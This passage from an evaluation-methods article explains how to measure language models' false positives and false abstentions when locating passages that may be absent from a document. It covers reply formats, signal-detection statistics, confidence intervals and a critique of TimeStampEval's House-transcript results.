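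In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is missing. They put all 20 answer options for each group of five questions about a long text into a single list, and the model had to match each question to its answer. They then deleted the correct answers to two of the questions and told the model to write "none" for any question whose answer was not in the list, without saying how many there were. Answering one of those two questions anyway is a *false answer*, which corresponds to a false positive in passage search. Writing "none" for one of the other three is a *false abstention*, which corresponds to a false negative.

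For comparison, the same questions were asked one at a time, with "None of these answers is correct" printed among the options. This lowered the rate of false answers for all eleven models and raised the rate of false abstentions for ten. Because this comparison changes both the length of the list and the way the prompt offers "none", a third version separates the two by asking the questions one at a time but offering "none" only in the instructions. The table shows the results for five of the models, in percent.

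| Model | False answers: pooled list | False answers: single question, instruction | False answers: single question, printed option | False abstentions: pooled list | False abstentions: printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 97.5 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
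| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 93.0 | 38.0 | 3.2 | 26.8 |

Asking one question at a time produced nearly all of the improvement for Gemma 3 27B, while printing the option produced the improvement for the two Qwen models. On this set of texts, every model gave fewer false answers with the printed option than with the instruction. On a second set, of school reading exams, ten of eleven models did, and Qwen3-32B was marginally worse with the printed option (50.0% against 49.5%). The figures for false abstentions compare only the pooled list with the printed option, so they don't show how many false abstentions printing the option causes by itself. All models answered with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

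These results seem to conflict with Usman's, where open models rarely used an escape value although the schema listed it. This may be because "none" is one complete answer among four in a multiple-choice question, whereas the models in Usman's study had to choose the escape value separately for several fields, after a question that assumed people had reacted. Neither study tested this explanation, and an absence option that worked in an exam may not work in passage search.

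Eltahir and colleagues conclude that any abstention rate has to be reported with the format that produced it. The table supports this conclusion, since Qwen3-8B gave false answers to 97.5% of the unanswerable questions in one format and 45.7% in another, although the same answers were missing in both. A false-positive rate likewise describes a model in a particular format.

### A format to start from

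For requests with at most one correct location, three fields are enough. A present passage and a null target would produce these replies:

`{"status": "found", "start_ms": 19900, "end_ms": 23400}`

`{"status": "absent", "start_ms": null, "end_ms": null}`

The "status" field lets the model report absence as a complete answer with a single choice. The field should be required and allow only two values, one of which is "absent". That word is clearer than "false", which a program may confuse with an empty value. It is also clearer than "insufficient evidence", because the model has the whole document and the passage is either in it or not.

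The two time fields hold whole numbers, or null if the passage is absent. Null is better than zero for this because some recordings start at zero. Both fields should be required even when they are null, so that a missing field always indicates a fault.

The reply has no field for the text of the match, because a program can look that up from the times. It has no comment field either, because a model could put a disclaimer there and still invent the times, and an editing program would act on them anyway. GPT-5.5 did something similar in Usman's support tickets, where it put an honest disclaimer in one field and an invented sentiment in another. A comment field may be useful if people will read the replies, but it should not affect the score.

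The prompt should define "found" and "absent" by the same matching rule that the tester used for the labels. For the podcast, "found" would mean that the whole passage occurs, and "absent" would cover anything less. The prompt should not reveal how many requests are null targets.

Some schema tools can enforce the link between the fields, by allowing either "found" with two numbers or "absent" with two nulls. This rules out contradictions, but enforcement has its own problems. Ferguson and colleagues found that providers' structured-output modes can lower the share of valid replies. The alternative is to ask for JSON in the prompt and check it afterwards. McCammon did this with Anthropic's Claude models in a pilot and had no unreadable replies. Models can then skip a field or break the format, so the scoring program needs a rule for every case:

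| Reply to a null target | Score |
|---|---|
| "absent" with two nulls | Correct |
| "found" with two numbers, the second larger | False positive |
| "absent" with a time in either field | Invalid |
| "found" with a null or only one time | Invalid |
| A missing field, an unreadable reply or a refusal | Invalid |

The tester keeps invalid replies in the total and publishes how many there were of each kind. If a reply contradicts itself, it is also worth recording what the real pipeline would have done with it. A pipeline that reads only the times would use the location even though the reply is marked "absent", so the reply would be as harmful as a false positive.

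A short trial before the main test can show whether a model is able to use the format. The trial can use passages that are obviously absent, such as ones from a cookery book, even though they are too easy for the main test. If a model can reject them in prose but returns times for them in JSON, the format is the problem, and a high false-positive rate in the main test would be weak evidence of how well the model searches. The trial should also include a few passages that are obviously present, in case the model marks everything as absent.

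## Which errors to count and how to compute the rates

Once the tester has fixed the labels and the reply format, every valid reply falls into one of five classes:

| Passage | Reply | Outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The true location | Correct location | R |
| Present | Any other location | Wrong location | W |
| Present | "Absent" | False negative | M |
| Null target | "Absent" | Correct absence | A |
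| Null target | Any location | False positive | F |

If P is the number of requests whose passage is present and N is the number of null targets, the three error rates are:

- false-positive rate = F ÷ N
- false-negative rate = M ÷ P
- wrong-location rate = W ÷ P

Both P and N include invalid replies. Suppose a model receives 100 present passages and 100 null targets. It locates 90 of the present passages correctly, gives a wrong location for 4 and answers "absent" for 6. For the null targets, it gives 95 absence signals, 3 locations and 2 unreadable replies. The false-positive rate is 3%, the false-negative rate is 6% and the wrong-location rate is 4%. Dividing the 3 false positives by all 200 requests would give 1.5%, which would fall if the tester added more present passages, even if the model behaved the same.

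The wrong-location rate depends on how much error the tester tolerates. McCammon counts a start or end time that is off by exactly one sentence as a separate kind of error and reports an "adjusted accuracy" that accepts such replies.

Two trivial models show why a tester needs more than one of these rates. One always answers "absent", and the other always returns the times of the first sentence, which is never the passage requested.

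| Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Wrong-location rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always the first sentence | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each of these models gets a perfect score on at least one measure but is useless in practice. Overall accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the mix of requests. If 90% of requests have null targets, the model that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time.

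The matched design, in which the model looks for each passage in both documents, allows a stricter score. A pair counts as correct only if the model finds the passage in its source document and reports it absent from the other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 17 models this way in *AgentAbstain*, using 263 pairs of office-style tasks in which one version should be carried out and the other declined. Models that always act or always decline score zero. A model that acts at random with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

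Even models with similar paired scores can make different kinds of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired accuracy, 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. Reports therefore need to give the two separate rates next to any combined score.

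### Telling the cases apart and leaning towards one answer

A model may make many false positives because it can't distinguish null targets from present passages, or because it distinguishes them fairly well but gives a location whenever there is doubt. Signal-detection theory can separate these explanations. It assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence that the passage is present, and that the model gives a location when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for present passages and for null targets, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

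Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

In passage search, H is the share of present passages for which the model gives any location, and FA is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. A positive c indicates a leaning towards "absent", and a negative c a leaning towards giving a location. Four invented models illustrate the difference:

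| Model | Gives a location: present passages | Gives a location: null targets | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| B | 99% | 17% | 3.28 | −0.69 |
| C | 83% | 1% | 3.28 | 0.69 |
| D | 83% | 17% | 1.91 | 0 |

B makes 17 times as many false positives as C, but the two are equally good at distinguishing passages that are in the document from those that are not. D has the same false-positive rate as B but is much worse at making this distinction. A stricter prompt might be enough to fix B, but for D it would mostly replace false positives with false negatives.

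Real models differ in this way too. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which models decide whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 (the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should call the tool and its accuracy on cases where it should not). Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

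The wording of a prompt can move the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes 14 comparisons in which researchers tried to shift a model's leaning and no rate was stuck at an extreme. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, and the sensitivity in only 3. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, which may explain why offering a "none" option changes the error rates. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they added a strict instruction to check each task before acting. Claude Opus 4.7 then declined 93% of the tasks it should have declined, up from 79%, but also 41% of those it should have carried out, up from 19%. Its d′ hardly changed (1.73 before, 1.77 after). For Gemini 3 Flash, the same instruction raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90, so a prompt can sometimes also improve the sensitivity.

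These two numbers should only supplement the error rates. H includes wrong locations, so d′ overstates the ability of a model that often detects that a passage is present but can't find it. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of request. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three models answering factual questions, and it failed for all three. When it fails, a change in the threshold alone can change d′.

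Another problem is that d′ is infinite if a model makes no errors of one kind, because z(0%) is minus infinity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the standard remedy, a log-linear correction, which adds half an error to the count and one trial to the total. Zero false positives among 100 null targets becomes 0.5 in 101, and zero among 1,000 becomes 0.5 in 1,001. The larger test gives a d′ about 0.7 higher even though the model made no false positives in either test, so d′ is not very informative for a model that makes hardly any errors.

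### How many of the reported locations are false

The false-positive rate is the chance of an error when a passage is absent. A podcast producer may care more about the share of clips in the finished programme that are false. Among the locations a model reports, that share is F ÷ (R + W + F), and it depends heavily on how many requests are null targets.

Take a model that correctly locates 95% of present passages, answers "absent" for the other 5%, and has a false-positive rate of 5%. It receives 1,000 requests:

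| Share of requests that are null targets | Correct locations | False positives | Share of reported locations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| 50% | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| 90% | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A pipeline that takes nearly all its quotations from the recording would rarely broadcast a wrong clip, while someone checking a long list of mostly invented quotations would find almost a third of the "matches" false. A test with equal numbers of present passages and null targets resembles neither situation. The tester should therefore publish the separate rates, so that users can apply them to their own mix of requests.

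The same arithmetic applies to "absent" answers. If only 10% of the passages are absent, the model correctly reports 95 of them but also answers "absent" for 45 passages that are present, so 45 of its 140 "absent" answers are wrong. A pipeline that silently drops every quotation marked "absent" would lose those 45 genuine quotations.

*HALLMARK* (2026) provides a real example from software that flags invented references in academic papers. If 2% of references are invented, a rate described in the paper as realistic for a publication venue, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are correct. Most flags are wrong because there are 49 genuine references for every invented one, and each genuine reference might trigger a false alarm.

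### False commitment and false abstention on the same questions

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design to measure both kinds of error. Its benchmark, ArcticAbstain, has 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings in Arctic research papers. In one version, the options are the correct answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The other version replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Abstaining in the first version is a false abstention, as in Eltahir and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Choosing any answer in the second is a *false commitment*, which Eltahir and colleagues call a "false answer".

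Eight models answered each version three times, giving 9,312 responses. The table shows both error rates and how much more often each model abstained after the correct answer was removed.

| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Increase in abstention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 |
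| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct answer, so most of its apparent caution did not depend on whether the answer was there. On average, removing the correct answer increased abstention by only 5.05 points. Judged by false commitment alone, ChatGPT Astra would look far better than the others.

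With these rates, d′ is about 0.31 for Astra, 0.28 for Fable 5.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three are close to zero, the value for a model that can't tell the two versions apart. Some of the models abstain much more readily than others, but they differ very little in how well they detect a missing answer.

The questions are hard. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, and its scores imply that it chose the correct answer less than 60% of the time when there was one. A model that abstains because it doesn't know the answer may be behaving sensibly, so "false abstention" is a somewhat harsh name. In passage search the model has the document, so not knowing the answer is a weaker justification for abstaining, and the ArcticAbstain rates can't be used to predict the rates there. Software checked the questions and answers, but no specialist reviewed them, so some labels may be wrong.

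A paper should print its formulas, because two papers could report "recall" for the same replies and get different numbers. Wilcox and colleagues, for example, compute "abstention recall" by dividing correct abstentions by the sum of correct abstentions, false commitments and wrong choices on questions that had a correct answer. In passage search, this formula would mix wrong locations with false positives.

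### How uncertain a measured rate is

A model that makes 5 false positives on 100 null targets has a measured rate of 5%, but another 100 would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a true rate if the chance of 5 or more errors at that rate, or of 5 or fewer, is below 2.5%.

| Null targets | False positives | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
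|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 300 | 15 | 5% | 2.8% to 8.1% |

Most introductory textbooks give a simpler formula, the measured rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n), but it fails when errors are rare. If a test finds no errors, the square root is zero, so the interval is 0% to 0% whether the test had 20 null targets or 20,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

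Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. For 5 errors in 100, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, and the exact interval is close enough that the choice makes little practical difference. The exact interval is reasonable for false positives, because overstating the uncertainty does less harm than understating it when nobody will check the clips.

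When there are no errors, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate without software. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications.

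To show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 independent null targets with no errors. With only 30, having no errors is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. McCammon reports no false positives from the GPT-5 models, but how low a rate this supports also depends on the number of null targets. For 300 null targets, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.0% and the table gives 1.2%, because the rule is one-sided and the table's interval is two-sided.

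*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for losing its simplicity once a single error occurs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 null targets with one false positive and 628 with two. The tester has to choose the number of targets in advance, because adding more after each error until the result looks good would make the stated confidence wrong.

An upper limit on the error rate can also be used to estimate what share of reported locations could be false. This share can be large even after a perfect score on a small test, if most of the requested passages are absent. A model that makes no errors on 100 null targets could still have a true error rate of 3%. If 900 of 1,000 requests are for null targets and the model finds 95 of the 100 passages that are present, a 3% rate would produce 27 false positives, or 22% of all reported locations.

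### Repeated tries and related passages

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Asking for the same passage repeatedly breaks this assumption, because a model that wrongly claims to find a passage once will probably do so again. Suppose a tester asks for 20 null targets 15 times each and sees no false positives. The rule of three for 300 trials gives a limit of 1%. But if the model gives the same reply to a passage every time, the test has only 20 independent results, and the limit is about 14%.

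*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how closely repeated runs agree when models write code. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, where 0 means the runs are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. Treating all 495 runs, five per problem, as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard correction for correlated trials. If trials come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the tester divides the number of trials by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. For example, 300 null targets drawn as 25 passages from each of 12 speeches, with a correlation of 0.1 within each speech, have a design effect of 3.4 and provide about as much information as 88 independent targets.

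The *clustered standard error* estimates this effect from the results themselves. A standard error measures how much a rate would typically vary from one test to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of trials, s is 1 for a false positive and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different trials in the same group. If trials in a group tend to err together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

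Suppose a tester asks for 20 null targets five times each and sees five false positives, a rate of 5%. The ordinary standard error is 2.2 points. If all five errors are on one passage, the clustered standard error is 4.9 points, the same as for 20 independent trials. If the errors are on five different passages, it is 1.9 points. Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

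Resampling by passage is an alternative that also works for more complicated measures. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, follows the standard rule of drawing whole groups instead of individual trials. For 20 passages with five tries each, the steps are:

1. Draw 20 passages at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep all five tries for each one drawn.
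2. Compute the false-positive rate for this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Wilcox and colleagues did this 10,000 times for ArcticAbstain, keeping both versions of a question and all three tries together. The interval for Astra's 11.1-point increase in abstention was 5.7 to 16.6 points. They also adjusted their significance tests because testing eight models at the 5% level gives up to a one-in-three chance of at least one false finding. After the adjustment, only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant.

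Resampling can produce sets for which a measure is undefined. For example, the share of reported locations that are false is undefined if a set contains no reported locations. *MisleadQA* (2026), which resamples its questions by source, treats such cases as undefined rather than as zero, which would make the model look better than it is.

Neither clustered standard errors nor resampling helps when there are no false positives, because the standard error is then zero and every resampled set has a rate of zero. It is safest to apply the exact interval or the rule of three to the number of different passages, ignoring the repeats. Bowyer and colleagues found that even when a small test does contain some errors, both methods give intervals that are too narrow. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups was reliable at every size. Miller's formulas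 suit tests with hundreds of passages or more.

Repeated tries are still useful for checking whether a model's reply to a given passage is stable. Miller advises averaging the tries for each question and treating each average as one observation. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second try reduces the variance of the estimated score by a third. More tries can't reduce it by more than two thirds in total, but adding new passages can.

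New passages from the same transcript may also resemble one another. They share speakers, topics and transcription errors, and the model searches the same document for all of them. Three hundred null targets in one transcript can support a claim about that transcript, but a claim about House debates in general requires many transcripts and resampling by transcript.

### How many null targets a comparison needs

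Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one that is zero. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 2% for single sentences and 10% for ten-sentence passages. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ 0.08² ≈ 135

independent null targets of each length. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, and 0.08 is the difference between the rates. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number if the rates were otherwise similar.

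A matched design with 12 passages of each length from each of two days has only 24 null targets per length. If the rate for single sentences were 2%, the rate for ten-sentence passages would have to be roughly 30% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A smaller increase could easily go unnoticed, and one or two extra errors at one length could be mistaken for a trend.

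## The House transcript experiment and its results by passage length

*TimeStampEval* mostly measures how well models locate passages that are in a transcript, but it includes one short test of how they respond to passages that are absent. That test produced eleven false positives, all from Google's Gemini models on passages of five or ten sentences.

McCammon drew the passages from the House transcript of June 12, 2025 and had six models look for them in the transcript of June 11. The June 11 sitting lasted four hours and four minutes, and the transcription software turned it into 2,772 sentences, or about 120,000 tokens. The passages were 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 sentences long, with six of each length, and each model received each passage three times. That gives 18 trials for every combination of model and length, 90 for each model and 540 in total.

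The prompt put the request before the transcript. In the transcript, each sentence came before its times:

`The House will be in order. start_ms: 34090, end_ms: 35050;`

Models generally located passages that were in the transcript best with this layout. In an earlier run with reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash located 91% of passages with it, but only 39% when the times came before each sentence and the request came after the transcript. McCammon didn't test absent passages in any other layout, so the results may not hold for transcripts in the software's own JSON format.

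The absence signal was 0 ms for both the start and the end. In the main run, to which this test belongs, the three GPT-5 models reasoned at medium effort and the Gemini models decided for themselves how much to reason. McCammon prints the false-positive rates as percentages, from which the counts follow, since 5.6% of 18 trials is one error:

| Model | 1 sentence | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
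| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 5 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 5 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 90 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 90 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 90 |

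McCammon calls the models "uniformly strong" at rejecting absent passages and the Gemini rates on longer ones "slightly elevated", which understates 4 errors in 18. McCammon also finds the higher error rates on longer passages somewhat counterintuitive, since ten consecutive sentences from one day should differ more clearly from another day's debate than a single sentence does. The pattern rests on eleven errors, so it makes sense to check how much they can establish before looking for a cause.

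### The figure in the abstract

In the abstract, McCammon writes that the system rejects absent passages "with 95–100% accuracy" and calls this a critical safeguard for production. That range is close to the models' averages over the five lengths, which are 94.4% for Flash and Flash-Lite, 98.9% for Pro and 100% for the GPT-5 models. The short passages pull these averages up, since no model made an error at three of the five lengths. For a podcast that uses long quotations, the relevant figures are those for ten-sentence passages, where Flash rejected 83% of absent passages and Flash-Lite 78%.

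The abstract also attributes the result to a study of Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten transcripts from 1989 to 2025. But the paper describes that study only for passages that were in the transcripts, and the only test it describes with absent passages searched a single document. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think the rejection rate stayed consistent across decades of debates.

### What eighteen trials can establish

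The exact 95% intervals for these counts are wide, even on the generous assumption that all 18 trials are independent:

| False positives in 18 trials | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval | Passages that could account for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 18.5% | none |
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.1% to 27.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 11.1% | 1.4% to 34.7% | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 3.6% to 41.4% | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 22.2% | 6.4% to 47.6% | 2 to 4 |

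The intervals for one error and four errors mostly overlap, so the test can't rank Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. A result of zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 18.5%. If a model always gives the same reply to the same passage, there are only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to 46%. In that case, a model that falsely claimed to find one in ten absent passages would make no errors at a given length 53% of the time.

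Replies to the same passage did vary somewhat. Pro made one error at length 10, so it must have correctly rejected that passage on its other two tries. At length 5, Flash made two errors and Flash-Lite made one, so neither model got any passage wrong on all three tries. The 18 trials therefore provide as much information as somewhere between 6 and 18 independent results.

Pooling the three Gemini models makes the pattern look stronger. They made no errors in 54 trials at each of the three shortest lengths, 3 in 54 at length 5 (5.6%) and 8 in 54 at length 10 (14.8%). If the trials were independent and length made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 0 and 8 errors would occur about 0.6% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

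But the three models were looking for the same six passages. At length 10, two passages could account for all eight errors, and a single passage could account for seven: three from Flash, three from Flash-Lite and one from Pro. At least two passages must be involved, because Flash-Lite made four errors and had only three tries at each passage. At length 5, one passage could account for all three errors.

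Counting passages is safer than counting trials. Of the 30 passages in the test, at least three and at most nine misled a Gemini model. If only three did, one had five sentences and two had ten. If length made no difference, three passages chosen at random from the 30 would be at least this skewed towards longer passages in 110 of 4,060 possible combinations, or 2.7%. Counting equally skewed results in the other direction doubles this to 5.4%, just above the usual threshold for significance. This figure would be 23% if one fewer ten-sentence passage had misled a model. If nine passages did, they would include all six with ten sentences, and the figure would be less than one in 300,000.

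The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth. Even in the weakest case, pure chance is a somewhat implausible explanation, so something about the long passages probably misled the Gemini models. It is less certain that their length was the cause. There were only six passages at length 10, so one or two that happened to resemble the other day's debate would be enough to produce the pattern.

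The comparison between the two companies has the same weakness, because the GPT-5 models' 270 error-free trials used the same 30 passages. If three of those passages misled a Gemini model and none misled a GPT-5 model, a simple sign test gives a 25% probability that chance would produce such a one-sided split. With nine such passages, the probability is 0.4%. Each GPT-5 model made no errors in 90 trials, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 4.0% if the trials are independent, and up to 11.6% if only the 30 passages are independent.

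### Accuracy on passages that are present

In the main test, the same six models looked for passages that were in the June 11 transcript, in the same layout. Each model searched for twelve passages of each length, three times each, for 36 trials per cell. A reply counts as correct only if both times are exactly right. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, rounded to whole numbers, with the false-positive rate at length 10 for comparison.

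| Model | 1 sentence | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | False positives at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 39 | 69 | 53 | 39 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 75 | 97 | 94 | 78 | 53 | 0 |

Average accuracy across the six models rises from 75.9% for single sentences to 93.1% for two, then falls to 76.4% for ten. McCammon describes this as an inverted U. Most of the fall comes from the two weakest models, Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. The other four average 95.8% for ten sentences, and their lowest average is 85.5%, for single sentences. McCammon suggests that a single sentence is less distinctive and easier to confuse with a near match.

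The effect of passage length depends on the layout. When the transcript is in JSON and the request comes before it, the six-model average rises from 66.2% for single sentences to 81.5% for five, then falls to 75.9% for ten. When the request comes after the transcript, the average stays between 62% and 66% at every length.

Flash located every five- or ten-sentence passage that was present, and those are the only lengths at which it claimed to find absent passages. In a larger run, McCammon drew 1,800 different passages from ten transcripts and gave Flash one try at each, with reasoning on. Flash located 95.0% of the single sentences and 97.8% of the ten-sentence passages, which confirms that it can reliably find long passages when they are present. That run had 360 passages of each length, sixty times as many as the absent-target test, but all of them were present, so it couldn't reveal false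 positives.

GPT-5 nano, by contrast, failed to locate ten-sentence passages in 17 of 36 trials but produced no false positives at any length. In these results, a model's accuracy in locating passages that are present does not reliably predict how often it claims to find absent ones.

Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. Pro located 80.6% of single sentences here and 91.7% in a separate run with the same layout and number of trials. That 11-percentage-point gap is as large as the rise in Flash's false-positive rate between lengths 3 and 5.

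### Why 22% correct does not mean 78% false negatives

Flash-Lite correctly located ten-sentence passages in 8 of 36 trials. Each of the other 28 could have been a false negative, a wrong location or an unusable reply.

The paper gives little information about what kinds of errors these misses were. Off-by-one errors, where the start or end is off by exactly one sentence, made up 1.7% of the Gemini models' replies in this layout, or about nine in 540 trials. At least 19 of Flash-Lite's 28 misses were therefore something else, but the paper doesn't show how many were absence signals, so its false-negative rate at length 10 could be anywhere from 0% to 78%.

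The two ends of that range imply very different behavior. If all 28 misses were absence signals, Flash-Lite answered "absent" for 28 of 36 present passages and 14 of 18 null targets. That is 77.8% of each, so its answers would have been unrelated to whether the passage was there. If none were absence signals, and all the replies were usable, it gave a location for every present passage and for only 22% of the null targets. It would then have been good at detecting that a passage was present, but would usually have given the wrong location.

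The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5 nano's zero false positives. Its 17 misses at length 10 may have been wrong locations, or it may have often answered "absent" to long requests. If it did, that tendency would partly explain the lack of false positives.

Flash scored perfectly in 72 trials at lengths 5 and 10, so it had no false negatives in them. Its false-positive rate on ten-sentence passages was 17%, although that rate was measured on different passages.

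### What the paper leaves out

Four missing pieces of information would resolve most of these doubts:

- a check that the June 12 passages were absent from the June 11 transcript;
- the result for each passage;
- the locations that the models returned;
- the number of absence signals for passages that were present.

The absence check matters because the front pages of the Congressional Record (2025) for June 11 and the Congressional Record (2025) for June 12 begin with almost the same text. On both days the House met at 10 a.m. and heard a letter from the Speaker appointing a member to preside, with only the date and the name changed. A long passage from the opening minutes of June 12 could therefore share whole sentences with June 11. In the main test, McCammon placed at least one passage of each length within 200 sentences of the start of the transcript. If the June 12 passages followed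 the same rule, some may have come from near this opening.

The subjects also overlapped. The June 11 transcript has eight mentions of $9.4 billion in rescissions, cancellations of spending Congress has already approved. The Congressional Record's *Rescissions Act of 2025* (2025) shows the House taking up a rescissions bill, H.R. 4, on June 12. The Record also shows that members were due to vote later that day on both that bill and H.R. 2056, the District of Columbia bill debated on June 11.

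The GPT-5 models' results make it unlikely that any of the June 12 passages also appeared in full in the June 11 transcript. GPT-5 located 89% to 100% of present passages, depending on their length, and GPT-5 mini located 81% to 100%. If the June 11 transcript had contained a complete June 12 passage, the two models would almost certainly have returned its location at least once in six tries, and McCammon would have counted a false positive. Neither model ever returned a location for a June 12 passage.

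Part of a passage may still appear in the June 11 transcript. If a ten-sentence passage shared one stock sentence with the transcript and Flash returned the times of that sentence, the fault would be milder than pointing to unrelated text. The part of the prompt that McCammon prints describes the model as an expert in "exact text matches", which favours the strict reading that the whole passage must match. The paper does not include the rest of the instructions.

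Results for each passage would show whether three passages or nine misled the Gemini models. Listing the returned locations would take even less space, since they are only eleven pairs of numbers. They would show whether Flash and Flash-Lite returned the same location, whether the range covered ten sentences or one, what the text there had in common with the request, and whether any of the eleven was a half-filled absence signal, such as "0 to 5,000".

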